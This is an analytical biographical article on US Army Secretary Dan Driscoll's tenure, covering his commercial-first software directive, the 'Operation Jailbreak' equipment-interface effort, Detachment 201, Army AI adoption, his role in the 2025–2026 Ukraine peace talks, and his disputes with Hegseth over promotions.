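In the autumn of 2025 Driscoll said that the large contractors had "conned" the Army into buying elaborate systems, according to Defense Daily's *Army Secretary Says Primes 'Conned' With Exquisite Systems, Unveils Sweeping Acquisition Overhaul*. He put the Army's purchases under six new portfolio executives, each in charge of a group of related products, so that one person would be accountable for decisions that several offices had shared. The Army began the change in early October and expected it to be working by January 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*. It started slightly before Hegseth announced his own overhaul of buying across the Pentagon in November. The Army had also started Fuze, a $750 million fund for small and medium-sized companies.

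Software came later. On 22 July 2026 Driscoll signed Army Directive 2026-19, which the Army published in August. An official who needs new software must now consider the options in this order:

1. A commercial product as the company sells it.
2. A commercial product that the company or the Army configures for military use.
3. Custom development, which Driscoll wrote should be "extremely rare". Officials may authorise it only when "no commercial solution can meet a significant portion of operational needs".

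This exception is narrower than it may look, because a product that does 70% of what a unit needs presumably meets "a significant portion" of its needs. The programme manager would then have to buy it and either pay the vendor to add the rest or do without it.

Driscoll also changed how the Army buys and develops software, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. All Army software development must now use the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of Pentagon rules from 2020 for delivering software in small, frequent releases. Managers may combine it with other pathways, and programmes already on a different pathway switch at their next major decision. When a company's product has more than one use, contracting officers should buy it through an Army-wide contract if one is available.

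The Army made commercial solutions openings and "other transactions" its default methods for buying software, though officials had previously treated them as fallbacks. In a commercial solutions opening, the Army describes a problem and invites companies to propose products, instead of writing a long specification as it traditionally did. "Other transactions" are agreements outside most of the normal procurement rules. The Army aims to have a basic working version in use within months, according to Bennet (2026), in *US Army Moves to Commercial-First Model for Software Acquisition*.

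Testing and security requirements also become lighter. Testers should automate their work and, "when feasible", accept the vendor's own data. Cybersecurity officials should give continuous approvals, so that updates don't each need a new review, and should accept approvals from other parts of the Army. These changes will save time, but vendors have an interest in favourable test results, so the reliability of the testing depends heavily on how often testers decide that accepting vendor data is feasible.

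Parts of Driscoll's directive were not new. It replaced a March 2024 policy, summarised in the U.S. Army's *Army announces new policy to drive adoption of agile software development practices*, in which the previous Army leadership had told officials to use the same pathway as much as possible and to cut duplicate testing. In March 2025 Hegseth had made the pathway "preferred" across the Pentagon and the two contracting methods the default for it, as MITRE's *Acquiring Commercial Solutions* records. Driscoll went further by making the pathway mandatory for the Army and almost ruling out custom software. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, later credited him with switching the Pentagon to commercial software, but this overstates his role, since an Army directive applies only to the Army.

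Two days before Driscoll signed the policy, Green (2026) argued in *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* that AI agents had made it practical for the armed services to build more of their software themselves. If that is right, Driscoll restricted custom work just as it was becoming cheap. A defender of the policy could answer that writing software is only part of the expense, because somebody also has to maintain it for years.

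Driscoll left office six weeks after signing. His acquisition chief had two years to turn the directive into a permanent regulation.

### "Jailbreaking" the Army's equipment

An army that buys from many companies needs their products to work together, and Driscoll thought Ukraine was well ahead of the US Army in this. He said the Ukrainians' open system let nearly all their sensors and radars share information, so they could do things "that we just can't do yet".

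A radar and a missile launcher from different makers may use different data formats, which makes them hard to connect, and a maker that keeps its format secret can charge the Army for every new connection. In May 2026 Driscoll said that 450 programmers at Fort Carson, Colorado, were "jailbreaking all of our equipment", meaning opening up these closed systems. He was "cautiously optimistic" that they would finish hundreds of pieces within a month. The Army later said that the exercise, Operation Jailbreak, had shown that its systems could share information through open interfaces, but it did not say how many could.

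On 24 August 2026, nine days before he left, Driscoll required such interfaces. According to *Dan Driscoll Issues Army Directive on Modular System Interfaces* (Edwards, 2026), contractors must provide documented connections through which the Army can read a system's data and control its functions, and may not use proprietary formats to block them. The rule covers old and new programmes of any size. One of the standards it lists is the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside data and tools, so complying with the rule should also make it easier to use language models with older equipment.

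This directive usefully complements the one on software, because the more the Army relies on commercial products, the more it needs to be able to replace one without rebuilding everything around it. But the acquisition chief had 90 days to issue guidance and 120 to report progress, and both deadlines fell after Driscoll's departure.

### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were:

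- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer and by then an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company

The Army named their unit Detachment 201, the Executive Innovation Corps. They would keep their jobs and serve roughly 120 hours a year as senior advisers on technology. An officer normally needs more than 15 years to reach that rank, and the four skipped the usual basic training. Brynt Parmeter, a Pentagon personnel official, had been working on the idea with Sankar before Driscoll took office.

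Critics saw a conflict of interest. Palantir, Meta and OpenAI all had military business or wanted it, and the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI three days after the ceremony. An executive in uniform might learn of the Army's purchasing plans before his competitors did, or nudge the Army towards his own company's products. The Army said the four would not work on projects that could bring money to them or their companies, and would not pass information to their employers.

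Barring advisers from working on particular contracts addresses the most obvious conflict of interest but does less about general advice. An adviser who tells the Army to buy more commercial software helps his whole industry, including his employer, without working on any contract. Such a rule would not have stopped the four men from influencing Directive 2026-19, though none of this shows that they did. The directive followed a year later, and Driscoll had plenty of reasons of his own to sign it.

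In September 2025 Driscoll praised a trial in which soldiers wore Meta's AI-enabled Ray-Ban glasses while repairing vehicles. The glasses recorded the repairs, and a generative model then used the recordings to guide less experienced mechanics. Driscoll liked that the Army could test, for about $400 a pair, glasses that Meta may have spent billions developing. Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was by then an Army adviser, though he may have had no part in the trial.

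### AI in offices, command posts and targeting

Driscoll complained at his confirmation hearing that the Army got new AI models no earlier than China did. As secretary, he invited 15 chief executives to an AI war game and asked what they were developing that could help the Army handle data in "contested environments", where an enemy jams or cuts connections. He also described Ukraine's drone and sensor data as an "incredible treasure trove" for training AI, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Secretary Signals Demand for UAS and C-UAS Tech*.

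The Army already had language models for office work before Driscoll arrived. Staff could use CamoGPT, a chatbot built by Army engineers, or a commercial workspace from Ask Sage. The largest expansion came from the Pentagon in December 2025, when Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a site that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini. Staff used these tools mostly to draft, summarise and search documents. In July 2026 Green described the services as still rolling out chat tools when they could have been using agents.

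Command software was further from completion. In 2025 the 4th Infantry Division began testing apps on rugged tablets in place of the trucks and racks of radios that fill an Army command post. A smaller post is harder to find and hit. The defence company Anduril led the work under a prototype contract worth about $100 million. Outside experts warned that commercial-style devices might be easier to hack and might not survive combat. In September 2025 an internal Army memo rated an early version of the system a very high security risk. The Army said it had since dealt with the problems.

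The Army showed some signs of progress the next summer. Bennet (2026), in *Army Contracting Command Exec Director Highlights Efforts to Accelerate Software Acquisition*, reported that new command software had cut one task from 17 minutes to less than one. The Army's contracting command was still trying to combine separate contracts for identical software, which suggests how much duplication Driscoll's directive had to address.

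AI was also already part of targeting. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images and other sensor data and marks possible targets for people to examine. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, so Driscoll deserves little credit or blame for it. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

The Army signed very large software deals of its own under Driscoll. In the summer of 2025 it replaced 75 contracts with a single Palantir agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Palantir's chief technology officer had received his Army commission less than two months earlier. In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $20 billion for its Lattice software and related hardware. The Army does not have to spend the full amount of either deal. A single agreement should bring lower prices and less paperwork, but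 it also makes the supplier harder to replace.

When Driscoll spoke about the limits of human control, he usually meant in defence against drones, which he wanted to be cheap, fast and automated. In September 2025 he called a drone swarm "a nearly impossible idea for even human beings" to handle. This is a reasonable argument for letting software shoot down drones, since a person cannot aim at dozens of them in a few seconds, but it does not settle whether software should ever choose a human target.

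That decision was above Driscoll's authority in any case. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, in force when he became secretary, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". He could choose which systems the Army bought, but he could not waive that requirement.

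## The Ukraine peace talks, from November 2025

In early November 2025 Driscoll was preparing to visit Kyiv to study Ukraine's drones. By the end of the month he had handed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy an American peace plan, joined the Geneva talks where it was rewritten, and taken the new version to the Russians in Abu Dhabi. He had no diplomatic experience, and negotiating with foreign governments is not normally part of an Army Secretary's job.

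The dates of the talks and most of the participants are publicly documented. The evidence for why Trump chose Driscoll and what Driscoll said in private comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously.

### Why Trump sent him

Bertrand and Cohen report in *How Trump's 'drone guy' became central to the US effort* that Driscoll was at the White House preparing for the drone trip when Trump told him to quickly bring Ukraine back to peace talks with Russia. US officials credited the idea to Vance, Driscoll's friend from law school, in Axios' *The rise of Dan Driscoll, Army secretary turned envoy* (2025). It also helped that Driscoll already had plans to be in Ukraine, as a senior US official pointed out in Military Times' *How the US Army secretary became a key figure in Ukraine peace* (2025).

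The administration also seems to have thought that soldiers would make more progress than diplomats. One person familiar with the discussions told Bertrand and Cohen that an "Army-to-Army" conversation looked promising because the US Army had trained and equipped Ukraine's forces for more than a decade. The Wall Street Journal reported a similar belief that the Russians would be open to negotiating with US military officials. This reasoning applied better to the generals who travelled with Driscoll than to Driscoll, a civilian and former lieutenant.

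Hegseth was the more obvious person to send from the Pentagon, but his relations with the Ukrainians had started badly. CNN reported that he had paused weapons shipments several times without first telling them or the White House, and one of its sources said this was part of the reason for choosing Driscoll.

### Three days in Kyiv

Driscoll arrived on 19 November with Gen. George and Gen. Christopher Donahue, who commanded the Army's forces in Europe and Africa. Lt. Gen. Curtis Buzzard, who ran the US effort to supply and train Ukraine's forces, and Michael Weimer, the Army's most senior enlisted soldier, also came. Driscoll was the most senior Pentagon official known to have visited Ukraine since Trump's return to office, according to the Washington Post's *US pushes new Ukraine peace plan as Trump's Army secretary visits Kyiv* (2025). An Army spokesman called the trip a fact-finding mission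 that would also cover efforts to end the war. The delegation still received its briefings on drones, missiles and weapons production.

Driscoll met Zelenskyy on 20 November. Zelenskyy's office announced afterwards, in *President Met with U.S. Secretary of the Army Daniel Driscoll* (2025), that he had "officially received" a draft plan which the Americans thought could revive diplomacy. The two sides agreed to work through it. The wording was careful because Zelenskyy had accepted the document but none of its terms.

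The next day Driscoll met Rustem Umerov, secretary of Ukraine's national security council; Andrii Hnatov, chief of the general staff; and Kyrylo Budanov, head of military intelligence. Ukrainska Pravda's *US Army Secretary Driscoll, who brought "peace plan", holds third day* (2025) lists the whole delegation. He also met the speaker of parliament. According to The Independent, Zelenskyy said he spent almost an hour that Friday discussing the proposal with Vance and Driscoll.

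Late that evening Driscoll briefed ambassadors from NATO countries at the residence of Julie Davis, the acting head of the US embassy. People at the briefing described it to the Guardian and the Financial Times, and other outlets relayed their accounts. One participant quoted Driscoll as saying, "No deal is perfect, but it must be done sooner rather than later," according to the Irish Examiner's *US tells Nato if Zelenskyy does not sign peace deal Ukraine will* (2025). Driscoll said he was optimistic but warned that Washington would show little flexibility, and he would not discuss the details. He and Davis both repeated Trump's demand that Zelenskyy sign within six days, by Thanksgiving, 27 November, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US ramps up pressure on Ukraine to accept peace plan by Thursday* (2025).

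In arguing for signing, Driscoll said some of the disputed cities would end up "in Russian hands" whatever Ukraine did, so Ukraine had to ask how many lives it would sacrifice to delay that. He added, "The deal does not get better from here; it gets worse," as Babaiev quotes him from the Financial Times in *Trump's envoy Driscoll threatened Ukraine and Europe with worsening peace plan*.

Driscoll was reportedly even starker with the Ukrainians. Two anonymous sources told NBC News that he warned of an "imminent defeat" and said Russia could fight on indefinitely, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US army secretary warned during Kyiv visit that Ukraine could face defeat* (2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied NBC's story, but the reported warning is close to what several people heard Driscoll tell the ambassadors.

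### The 28 points

American media had the plan before Zelenskyy did, and PBS News Hour's *White House pushes new 28-point peace plan with concessions Ukraine previously rejected* reported on a full copy from a senior European official. The document Driscoll delivered was most likely the same text, in the judgement of OSW's *New US peace plan* (2025), an analysis by a Polish state think tank. Britain, France and Germany soon wrote a counter-proposal that followed the American structure, which makes the two easy to compare:

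| Issue | 28-point plan | British, French and German version |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The US and others treat Crimea, Luhansk and all of Donetsk as Russian in practice. Ukraine leaves the part of Donetsk it still holds. The front line freezes in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. | A ceasefire first. Talks on any land swaps then start from the front line. |
| Ukraine's army | At most 600,000 people | At most 800,000 in peacetime |
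| NATO | Ukraine never joins, and NATO puts no troops there. | Ukraine can join if every member agrees, which they did not at the time. NATO bases no troops there permanently in peacetime. |
| Security guarantee | A US guarantee, with conditions, in return for payment | A guarantee like Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause |
| Frozen Russian assets | $100 billion goes to US-led rebuilding in Ukraine, with half the profits for the US. More goes to a joint US-Russian fund. | The money stays frozen until Russia pays reparations. |
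| Elections in Ukraine | Within 100 days | As soon as possible after signing |

The hardest term for Ukraine was the withdrawal from Donetsk. Ukraine still held roughly a fifth of the region, which Russia had been trying to capture. Under the plan, this land would become a demilitarised zone that Russian troops could not enter, but the United States would recognise it as Russian in practice. In return, Russia would leave the small pockets it held outside the provinces it claimed.

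In exchange, Ukraine would get an American security guarantee. If Russia invaded again, the plan promised "a decisive coordinated military response", the return of all sanctions, and an end to recognition of Russia's gains. Ukraine would lose the guarantee if it invaded Russia. This went further than Washington's previous "final" offer, in April 2025, which had left the guarantees unspecified. But the promise would reassure Ukraine only if it trusted future presidents to keep it, and Ukraine would be relying on it with a capped army, while the plan put no limit on Russia's.

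Moscow would get several other things it wanted. The United States would lift its sanctions gradually, Russia could rejoin the G8 group of large economies, and Russian and Ukrainian leaders would receive an amnesty for war crimes. OSW concluded that the key provisions echoed Russian demands and were unacceptable to Kyiv.

### Who wrote it

As far as anyone has reported, Driscoll did not write the plan. Drozdiak, Nardelli and Parker (2025) reconstructed its origins for Bloomberg from several anonymous sources in *Secret U.S.-Russia talks led to plan that blindsided Ukraine*. Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy and a former property developer, drew it up with Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of President Vladimir Putin, at a meeting in Miami in October that Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner also attended. Rubio and Trump both learned the full details late, and Trump approved the plan once he had heard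 about it.

Accounts differ on how much of the text was Russian. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said Rubio had told him and a Democratic colleague that it was a Russian proposal and "not our peace plan". Rubio then wrote publicly that the United States had authored it, with input from Russia and Ukraine. US officials said Umerov had helped with the draft, but he described his role as technical and said he had approved nothing.

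Drozdiak and colleagues found that parts of the plan's English text read like a direct translation from Russian. In a leaked recording, Dmitriev talked of writing a paper "from our position" and passing it along informally, and Reuters traced the plan to a Russian document that the administration received in October. Together, this evidence suggests that much of the text came from Russia, and that Witkoff adopted it and Trump endorsed it. Driscoll's role was to persuade others to accept the plan.

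### Geneva and Abu Dhabi

On 22 November, the day after Driscoll told the ambassadors to expect little flexibility, Trump said the plan was not his final offer.

On Sunday 23 November the Americans met a Ukrainian delegation in Geneva, led by Zelenskyy's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak. Rubio was the senior American, and the American delegation also included Witkoff, Kushner and Driscoll, according to the BBC's *Who is Trump's 'drone guy' Dan Driscoll, taking key role in Ukraine*. British, French and German officials also took part in the consultations. That evening Washington and Kyiv announced an "updated and refined peace framework". They said in the White House's *Joint Statement on United States-Ukraine Meeting* (2025) that any agreement must "fully uphold Ukraine's sovereignty" and that the two presidents would make the final decisions.

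The new version had 19 points. The negotiators had shortened it by moving questions that belonged to the EU or NATO into separate discussions, but left them unresolved. The two governments did not publish the text, and Reuters' *US, Ukraine to continue work on refined peace plan to end war* (2025) noted that it was unclear how the revised plan would protect Ukraine from further attack. CNN described the plan as significantly amended from a draft that had heavily favoured Moscow, and credited Rubio and Driscoll with working out the new terms alongside the Ukrainians.

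Driscoll flew on to Abu Dhabi, where he met a Russian delegation on 24 and 25 November to present the shorter plan. The Kyiv Independent's *US holding Ukraine-Russia peace talks in Abu Dhabi, media reports* relates that his spokesman, Lt. Col. Jeff Tolbert, confirmed the talks on the record and said they were going well. Budanov had come with a Ukrainian team, which held talks with both the Americans and the Russians, according to sources in Espreso's *U.S. holds secret talks with Russia in Abu Dhabi* (2025). Driscoll seems to have had more responsibility here than at any of his other meetings that week, because neither Rubio nor Witkoff is reported to have been there.

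US officials said on 25 November that Ukraine had accepted the plan apart from minor details. But on 8 December Zelenskyy said that Ukraine would not cede land under pressure from Washington or Moscow, so either the officials had been too optimistic or Ukraine's acceptance had not covered territory. Russia had not accepted the new version either. The basic difficulty with the revision was that each change that made the plan tolerable to Ukraine gave Russia another reason to refuse it.

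Also on 25 November, Trump announced that Witkoff would meet Putin in Moscow and Driscoll would deal with the Ukrainians. This nominally made Driscoll the main US negotiator with Ukraine.

### Sidelined in December, back in January

The arrangement hardly got started. Kyiv expected Driscoll back within days, but he did not come. Espreso reported that he also cancelled an appearance in Paris on 1 December, when Zelenskyy was meeting President Emmanuel Macron. A Ukrainian official told reporters that the delegation was surprised and suggested that Driscoll "had not been allowed to come". On 2 December, Witkoff and Kushner spent nearly five hours with Putin in Moscow, but the Russian position did not visibly change.

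On 12 December the Telegraph reported that Hegseth had removed Driscoll from the talks for overstepping his brief. "He was seen to be exerting himself a bit too much," one source said, "and he had his hand slapped." Vialko, in *US Army Secretary removed from Ukraine talks, says The Telegraph*, and several other Ukrainian journalists repeated the story, but all relied on the Telegraph's unnamed sources. The Telegraph also described three factions competing over Ukraine policy, one around Vance, one around Rubio, and one around Witkoff and Kushner. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, denied any internal conflict.

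Somebody probably held Driscoll back, given the trips he missed. If he was removed from the talks, though, it was only for a few weeks. On 23 and 24 January 2026, American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators held their first three-way talks since the full-scale invasion, in Abu Dhabi, and the US government confirmed that Driscoll was there (Fortune's *Three-way talks between Ukraine, Russia and U.S. held in Abu Dhabi* (2026)).

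Driscoll was now one of five Americans at the talks. Axios' *U.S.-Russia-Ukraine trilateral talks to end war made progress* (2026) names the others as Witkoff, Kushner, the adviser Josh Gruenbaum and Gen. Alexus Grynkewich, who commanded US forces in Europe. Admiral Igor Kostyukov, head of Russian military intelligence, led the Russian team. Budanov, by then Zelenskyy's chief of staff, represented Ukraine with Umerov and Hnatov.

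After an opening session, the Russians and Ukrainians split into working groups, and the Americans moved between the rooms. They discussed Donbas (the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk), control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and the steps each side would take to show that the war was over. US officials were very hopeful afterwards. One said that at the closing lunch everybody looked "almost as they were friends". A Ukrainian official thought it was too early to tell whether Putin wanted to end the war.

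A second round in Abu Dhabi, on 4 and 5 February, produced an exchange of 314 prisoners, the first in five months. Driscoll was on the US team again for the third round, in Geneva on 17 and 18 February. The political talks stalled because the Russians insisted on the whole of Donbas, and the second day's session ended in under two hours. The officers discussing how to monitor a ceasefire reportedly made more progress. Their work came closest to the original reason for involving the Army, but monitoring could not begin until the politicians agreed to a ceasefire.

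The Geneva talks seem to have been Driscoll's last round. The negotiators had planned to meet again in Abu Dhabi but postponed the meeting because of the war with Iran, which also gave Driscoll a lot of work at home.

### Where the talks stood when he left, and where they stand now

By the summer of 2026 the negotiations had stalled over the same piece of land. In July Sergiy Kyslytsya, a Ukrainian negotiator, told Michigan Public in *Ukraine negotiator* (2026) that Putin was "obsessed" with the 15 to 20% of Donetsk that Russia did not occupy. That month the president of Kazakhstan proposed freezing the war and returning to talks, but the Kremlin's spokesman said a freeze was impossible given Kyiv's position. There was no ceasefire when Driscoll left office on 2 September. The White House described his role fairly accurately when it thanked him for, among other things, "assisting with negotiations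 between Russia and Ukraine", according to ABC News' *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns amid tensions with Hegseth* (2026).

The talks have continued without Driscoll. In October Zelenskyy offered a 60-day ceasefire so that Ukraine could hold a presidential election, and Russia turned it down. In November he said he was ready to freeze the war along the current front line.

Witkoff and Kushner now negotiate with both sides. In November they warned Moscow that it might not get better terms later, because a tougher Congress could send Ukraine more aid, as UNITED24 Media's *Trump Envoys Tell Moscow Time Is Running Out for Ukraine Peace Deal* reported. A year earlier, Driscoll had given Kyiv a similar warning that its terms might not improve.

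On 1 December 2026 the two envoys briefed members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the talks for the first time and drew criticism from Democrats (Meduza, *Witkoff and Kushner brief the Senate on Russia–Ukraine peace talks*, 2026). Kushner said that Washington hoped to share with Russia "very soon" ideas it had been developing with the Europeans (Vivdych, *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow as senators push*, 2026). He and Witkoff met Ukrainian, European and NATO representatives later that week to discuss their recent contacts with Moscow (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Kushner, Witkoff held another meeting with EU and Ukrainian officials*, 2026). As of 5 December there is no agreement.

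### Judgements of the envoy

American officials mostly praised Driscoll for his access. One told Axios that he was well liked, trusted and well connected in the government. A person familiar with the November talks told CNN that events had moved so fast that they were possible only because of "extreme trust" between Driscoll, Vance and Witkoff. An official quoted in The Independent's report also credited him with results, saying that a week before Abu Dhabi, talks with the Russians had been only a possibility.

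Kyslytsya, who dealt with Driscoll in person, called him "very active, engaging, willing to listen" in the Financial Times, though he also said that the conversation in Kyiv had not been smooth. This is probably the most useful testimony in Driscoll's favour because it comes from a named official on the side under pressure, but a diplomat would also speak well of an envoy he expected to meet again. *What Ukraine can expect from Trump's new envoy Driscoll* (Rzheutska, 2025) found that other observers in Ukraine thought he might give the talks new momentum. Arta Moeini of the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, a think tank, called him a pragmatist with no hostility to Ukraine.

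Comparable praise from European officials is hard to find. One senior official called the tone of the ambassadors' meeting "nauseating". Many articles repeated the word, but it seems to come from a single person who spoke to the Financial Times. European diplomats told the Telegraph that Driscoll had little interest in compromises that would favour Ukraine. He had also refused to say whether the United States considered accountability for Russian war crimes an important part of the deal.

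Some of this criticism belongs to the people who sent him. The terms came from Witkoff and Dmitriev, and the deadline from Trump, who was passing instructions through Vance and Witkoff. Driscoll could not have offered Ukraine a larger army or a different border on his own authority. But he was responsible for how he argued. Two days before the Americans sat down in Geneva and changed the plan, he told allies there was almost no room to negotiate. Either he didn't know how flexible Trump was, or he was bluffing. Ukraine did not sign by the Thanksgiving deadline.

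Driscoll's inexperience in diplomacy worried some observers. Oleksandr Merezhko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, said in the Kyiv Independent's *Who is Dan Driscoll, 'JD Vance's man' leading talks with Ukraine* (2025) that he didn't expect much from someone with no diplomatic background. Daniel Fried, a former US ambassador to Poland, told CNN that it mattered to have someone Trump trusted in the room, but that he needed somebody beside him who knew the details well enough to catch Russian tricks in the drafting. Rubio filled that role in Geneva, but it is not clear who did in Abu Dhabi, where Driscoll met the Russians with a text that was one day old.

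Oleksiy Melnyk, of the Razumkov Center in Kyiv, doubted that a former first lieutenant could judge the war at a strategic level, and said that Ukraine's position at the front was difficult but not critical. He also wondered whether Driscoll was just trying to please Trump. Driscoll's rank is a weak argument, because he had two four-star generals with him and presumably all the intelligence he wanted. But Melnyk's reading of the front has held up better than the one attributed to Driscoll. Eight months after the reported warning of imminent defeat, Ukraine still held most or all of the land in Donetsk that the plan would have required it to give up. Kyslytsya said in July that the Russians had kept telling the Americans that Russia would take the whole region within two or three months. Kyslytsya had good reason to sound confident, and Russia may yet capture the rest, but Driscoll's case for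 signing within six days depended on Ukraine losing it soon.

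## The conflict with Hegseth, to spring 2026

On 12 February 2026, a few days before the third round of Ukraine talks in Geneva, Hegseth ordered Driscoll to remove one of his closest advisers. Over the next seven weeks, two bigger disputes became public, over the promotion of four colonels and the dismissal of Gen. Randy George, the Army chief of staff.

Hegseth's actions in each case are fairly clear, and he has defended his approach before Congress. The evidence about his motives is much weaker, because nearly all of it comes from unnamed officials, some of whom plainly disliked him.

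### The rumoured successor

Rumours that Hegseth might lose his job began about three months after he took office. By April 2025 reporters had revealed that he had shared plans for strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, in two chats on the messaging app Signal, one of which included his wife, brother and lawyer. According to GZERO Media, a former spokesman for Hegseth described a month of "total chaos" at the Pentagon, and NPR reported that the White House was looking to replace him, although Trump defended him in public.

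Driscoll had then been Army Secretary for eight weeks. CNN later reported that people, including some inside the White House, increasingly mentioned him that spring as a possible successor to Hegseth, and that this greatly irritated Hegseth. AlterNet's *'Ruthless' Trump official’s 'explosive' anger could get him fired from Pentagon* relays CNN's account, in which a dozen current and former officials said that Hegseth tried to undermine or remove anyone he saw as a threat to his standing with Trump. A dozen is a good number of sources for a story like this, though the former officials may include people Hegseth had pushed out.

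Two former US officials told The Hill that tensions between Hegseth and Driscoll flared when Trump picked Driscoll to negotiate on Ukraine, according to *Pentagon turf war ramps up between Hegseth and Driscoll* (2026), QOSHE's repost of the article. While Driscoll was in Abu Dhabi, Responsible Statecraft noted gossip in Washington that Driscoll was sidelining his boss. One source told the New York Post that Hegseth "got very paranoid about Driscoll talking behind his back" to others in the military.

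Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, denied any rift and said Hegseth had "excellent working relationships". Mediaite's *Pete Hegseth Wracked by ‘Paranoia’ About Being Fired, Trump Administration Official Claims* includes both the Post's quotations and the denial, and adds that Parnell was a possible replacement for Driscoll.

### Orders Driscoll carried out

For most of 2025 Driscoll looked like a loyal member of the administration. In July he directed West Point to withdraw a job offer to Jen Easterly, who had run the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency under Biden, and to review its hiring policies. In August, according to Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, Driscoll asked for more National Guard troops for Trump's deployment in Washington, D.C. The deployment was still contentious the following spring, when Duckworth told him that the troops had "no valid mission"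 there (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of the Department of the Army*, 2026).

The Easterly case complicates the view of Driscoll as simply a defender of the Army's independence. West Point had chosen her, and Driscoll, a political appointee, overruled the choice. He evidently had no general objection to civilian leaders stepping in when the Army picked someone they did not want. The case does differ legally from the dispute over promotions, because an academy job offer has none of the protection that Congress gave to the decisions of a promotion board.

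### Col. David Butler

Butler was the Army's chief of public affairs and advised both Driscoll and George. He had travelled to Ukraine with Driscoll in November 2025. Earlier, he was the spokesman for Gen. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs and an opponent of Trump.

Griffin (2026), in *Hegseth orders removal of Army public affairs chief amid broader Pentagon purge*, reports that Hegseth had wanted Butler out for months and that Driscoll had resisted because of Butler's work on the Army's reorganisation. SOFREP's *Hegseth Forces Out Senior Pentagon Public Affairs Officer* cites a Washington Post report that Hegseth had raised the matter with Driscoll at least twice. Driscoll was already in Geneva when the story broke on 17 February.

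Hegseth had the authority to give this order. Driscoll assigned soldiers to their posts under Hegseth's control, so he could argue and delay but not refuse indefinitely.

Hegseth had less power over Butler's promotion. For the second year in a row, Butler was on the list of officers due to become brigadier generals, which had 34 names. Only the president can strike a name from such a list. Hegseth had instead held up the whole list for nearly four months, reportedly because of concerns about four or five of the officers. An Army official told Griffin that Butler had offered to take his own name off if it would help the others. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth reportedly pushes out Army chief of public affairs* (2026), he also filed to retire to help them.

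An officer who retires gives up his promotion, so Hegseth got an outcome that he could not have ordered directly.

The Army announced that Butler was retiring after 28 years of service, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and Driscoll thanked him as "an integral part of the Army's transformation efforts". The announcement did not mention any order. The order is known only from unnamed sources, but both Fox News and the Washington Post reported it.

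Hegseth's reason is less certain. Several reports suggested it was Butler's years with Milley, and they may be right. But Trump does not seem to have held that connection against Butler, as he publicly thanked him by name in 2025 for helping to organise the Army's 250th birthday parade.

The delay had lasted nearly four months by 17 February, so it began in late October 2025, about three weeks before Driscoll went to Kyiv. Hegseth's objections to the list therefore cannot have started as revenge for the Ukraine assignment, though his suspicion of Driscoll as a possible successor predated the assignment.

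### The four colonels

On 27 March the New York Times reported that Hegseth had blocked the promotions of four other colonels on the list, two Black men and two women. He had asked Driscoll and other Army leaders to remove the names, and took them off himself after they refused. Driscoll reportedly refused several times, citing the officers' experience. About three dozen officers remained on the list, most of them white men, according to the summary in Air Force Times (2026).

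The Times reported possible reasons for two of the four, neither of which would amount to misconduct. One of the men, an armour officer, had written a paper about why Black officers chose support roles over front-line combat. One of the women had served during the chaotic withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021.

Driscoll only had the power to recommend the removals, but his recommendation would have let Hegseth present them as the Army's own wish. Driscoll's refusal prevented that, though it did not stop Hegseth from recommending the removals to Trump.

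Later sources soon supported the main facts better than the original report had. In *Army secretary calls fired general 'transformational' after Hegseth ousted him* (Beynon and Lee, 2026), a US official confirmed that Hegseth had taken four colonels off the list before it went to the White House. Parnell called the story "recycled" and a distraction but did not dispute the removals. Then, on 29 April, Marilyn Strickland, a Democrat from Washington state, asked Hegseth in Congress for his grounds for the removals. He said this was one of many boards he would review and added, "I anticipate other officers will be removed also," according to the transcript in *Strickland Presses Pete Hegseth on Firing of General Randy George* (Office of Rep. Marilyn Strickland, 2026).

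Hegseth did deny one part of the reporting. At the same hearing, Derek Tran, a California Democrat, referred to a report that Hegseth's chief of staff had told Driscoll that Trump would not want to stand next to a Black female officer at military events. Hegseth interrupted him to say "That's not true" and called it "totally false reporting." *Representative Derek Tran Presses Secretary Pete Hegseth on Firing of Top General* (2026), published by Tran's office, reproduces the exchange. In May, when senators asked Driscoll about the promotions, he said he would never talk about his private conversations with Hegseth.

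Whether Hegseth acted lawfully depends partly on whether he removed the four officers from the list or only held their names back. On 12 May Driscoll told Senator Jack Reed that the "scroll", the formal list of nominees sent to the Senate, did not include them. He said that the administration could still submit another scroll with "the collective four" or with each officer separately. If so, Hegseth had split the list, and the four could still become generals.

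The duty to notify Congress covered removals but not delays, and an officer facing a delay may wait a long time.

It is less clear whether Hegseth has the authority to forward only part of a list. The Times reported that a Defense Secretary normally accepts or rejects a list as a whole, and that it was unclear whether Hegseth had overstepped his authority. Strickland read out a Pentagon instruction that lets Hegseth withhold a nomination in limited circumstances, such as new adverse information, a pending investigation or an incomplete file. She asked which applied to each officer, but Hegseth would not say.

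Reed spoke of five withheld names, not four. The fifth may have been Butler's, since he had been on the same list, but neither Reed nor Driscoll identified any of the officers.

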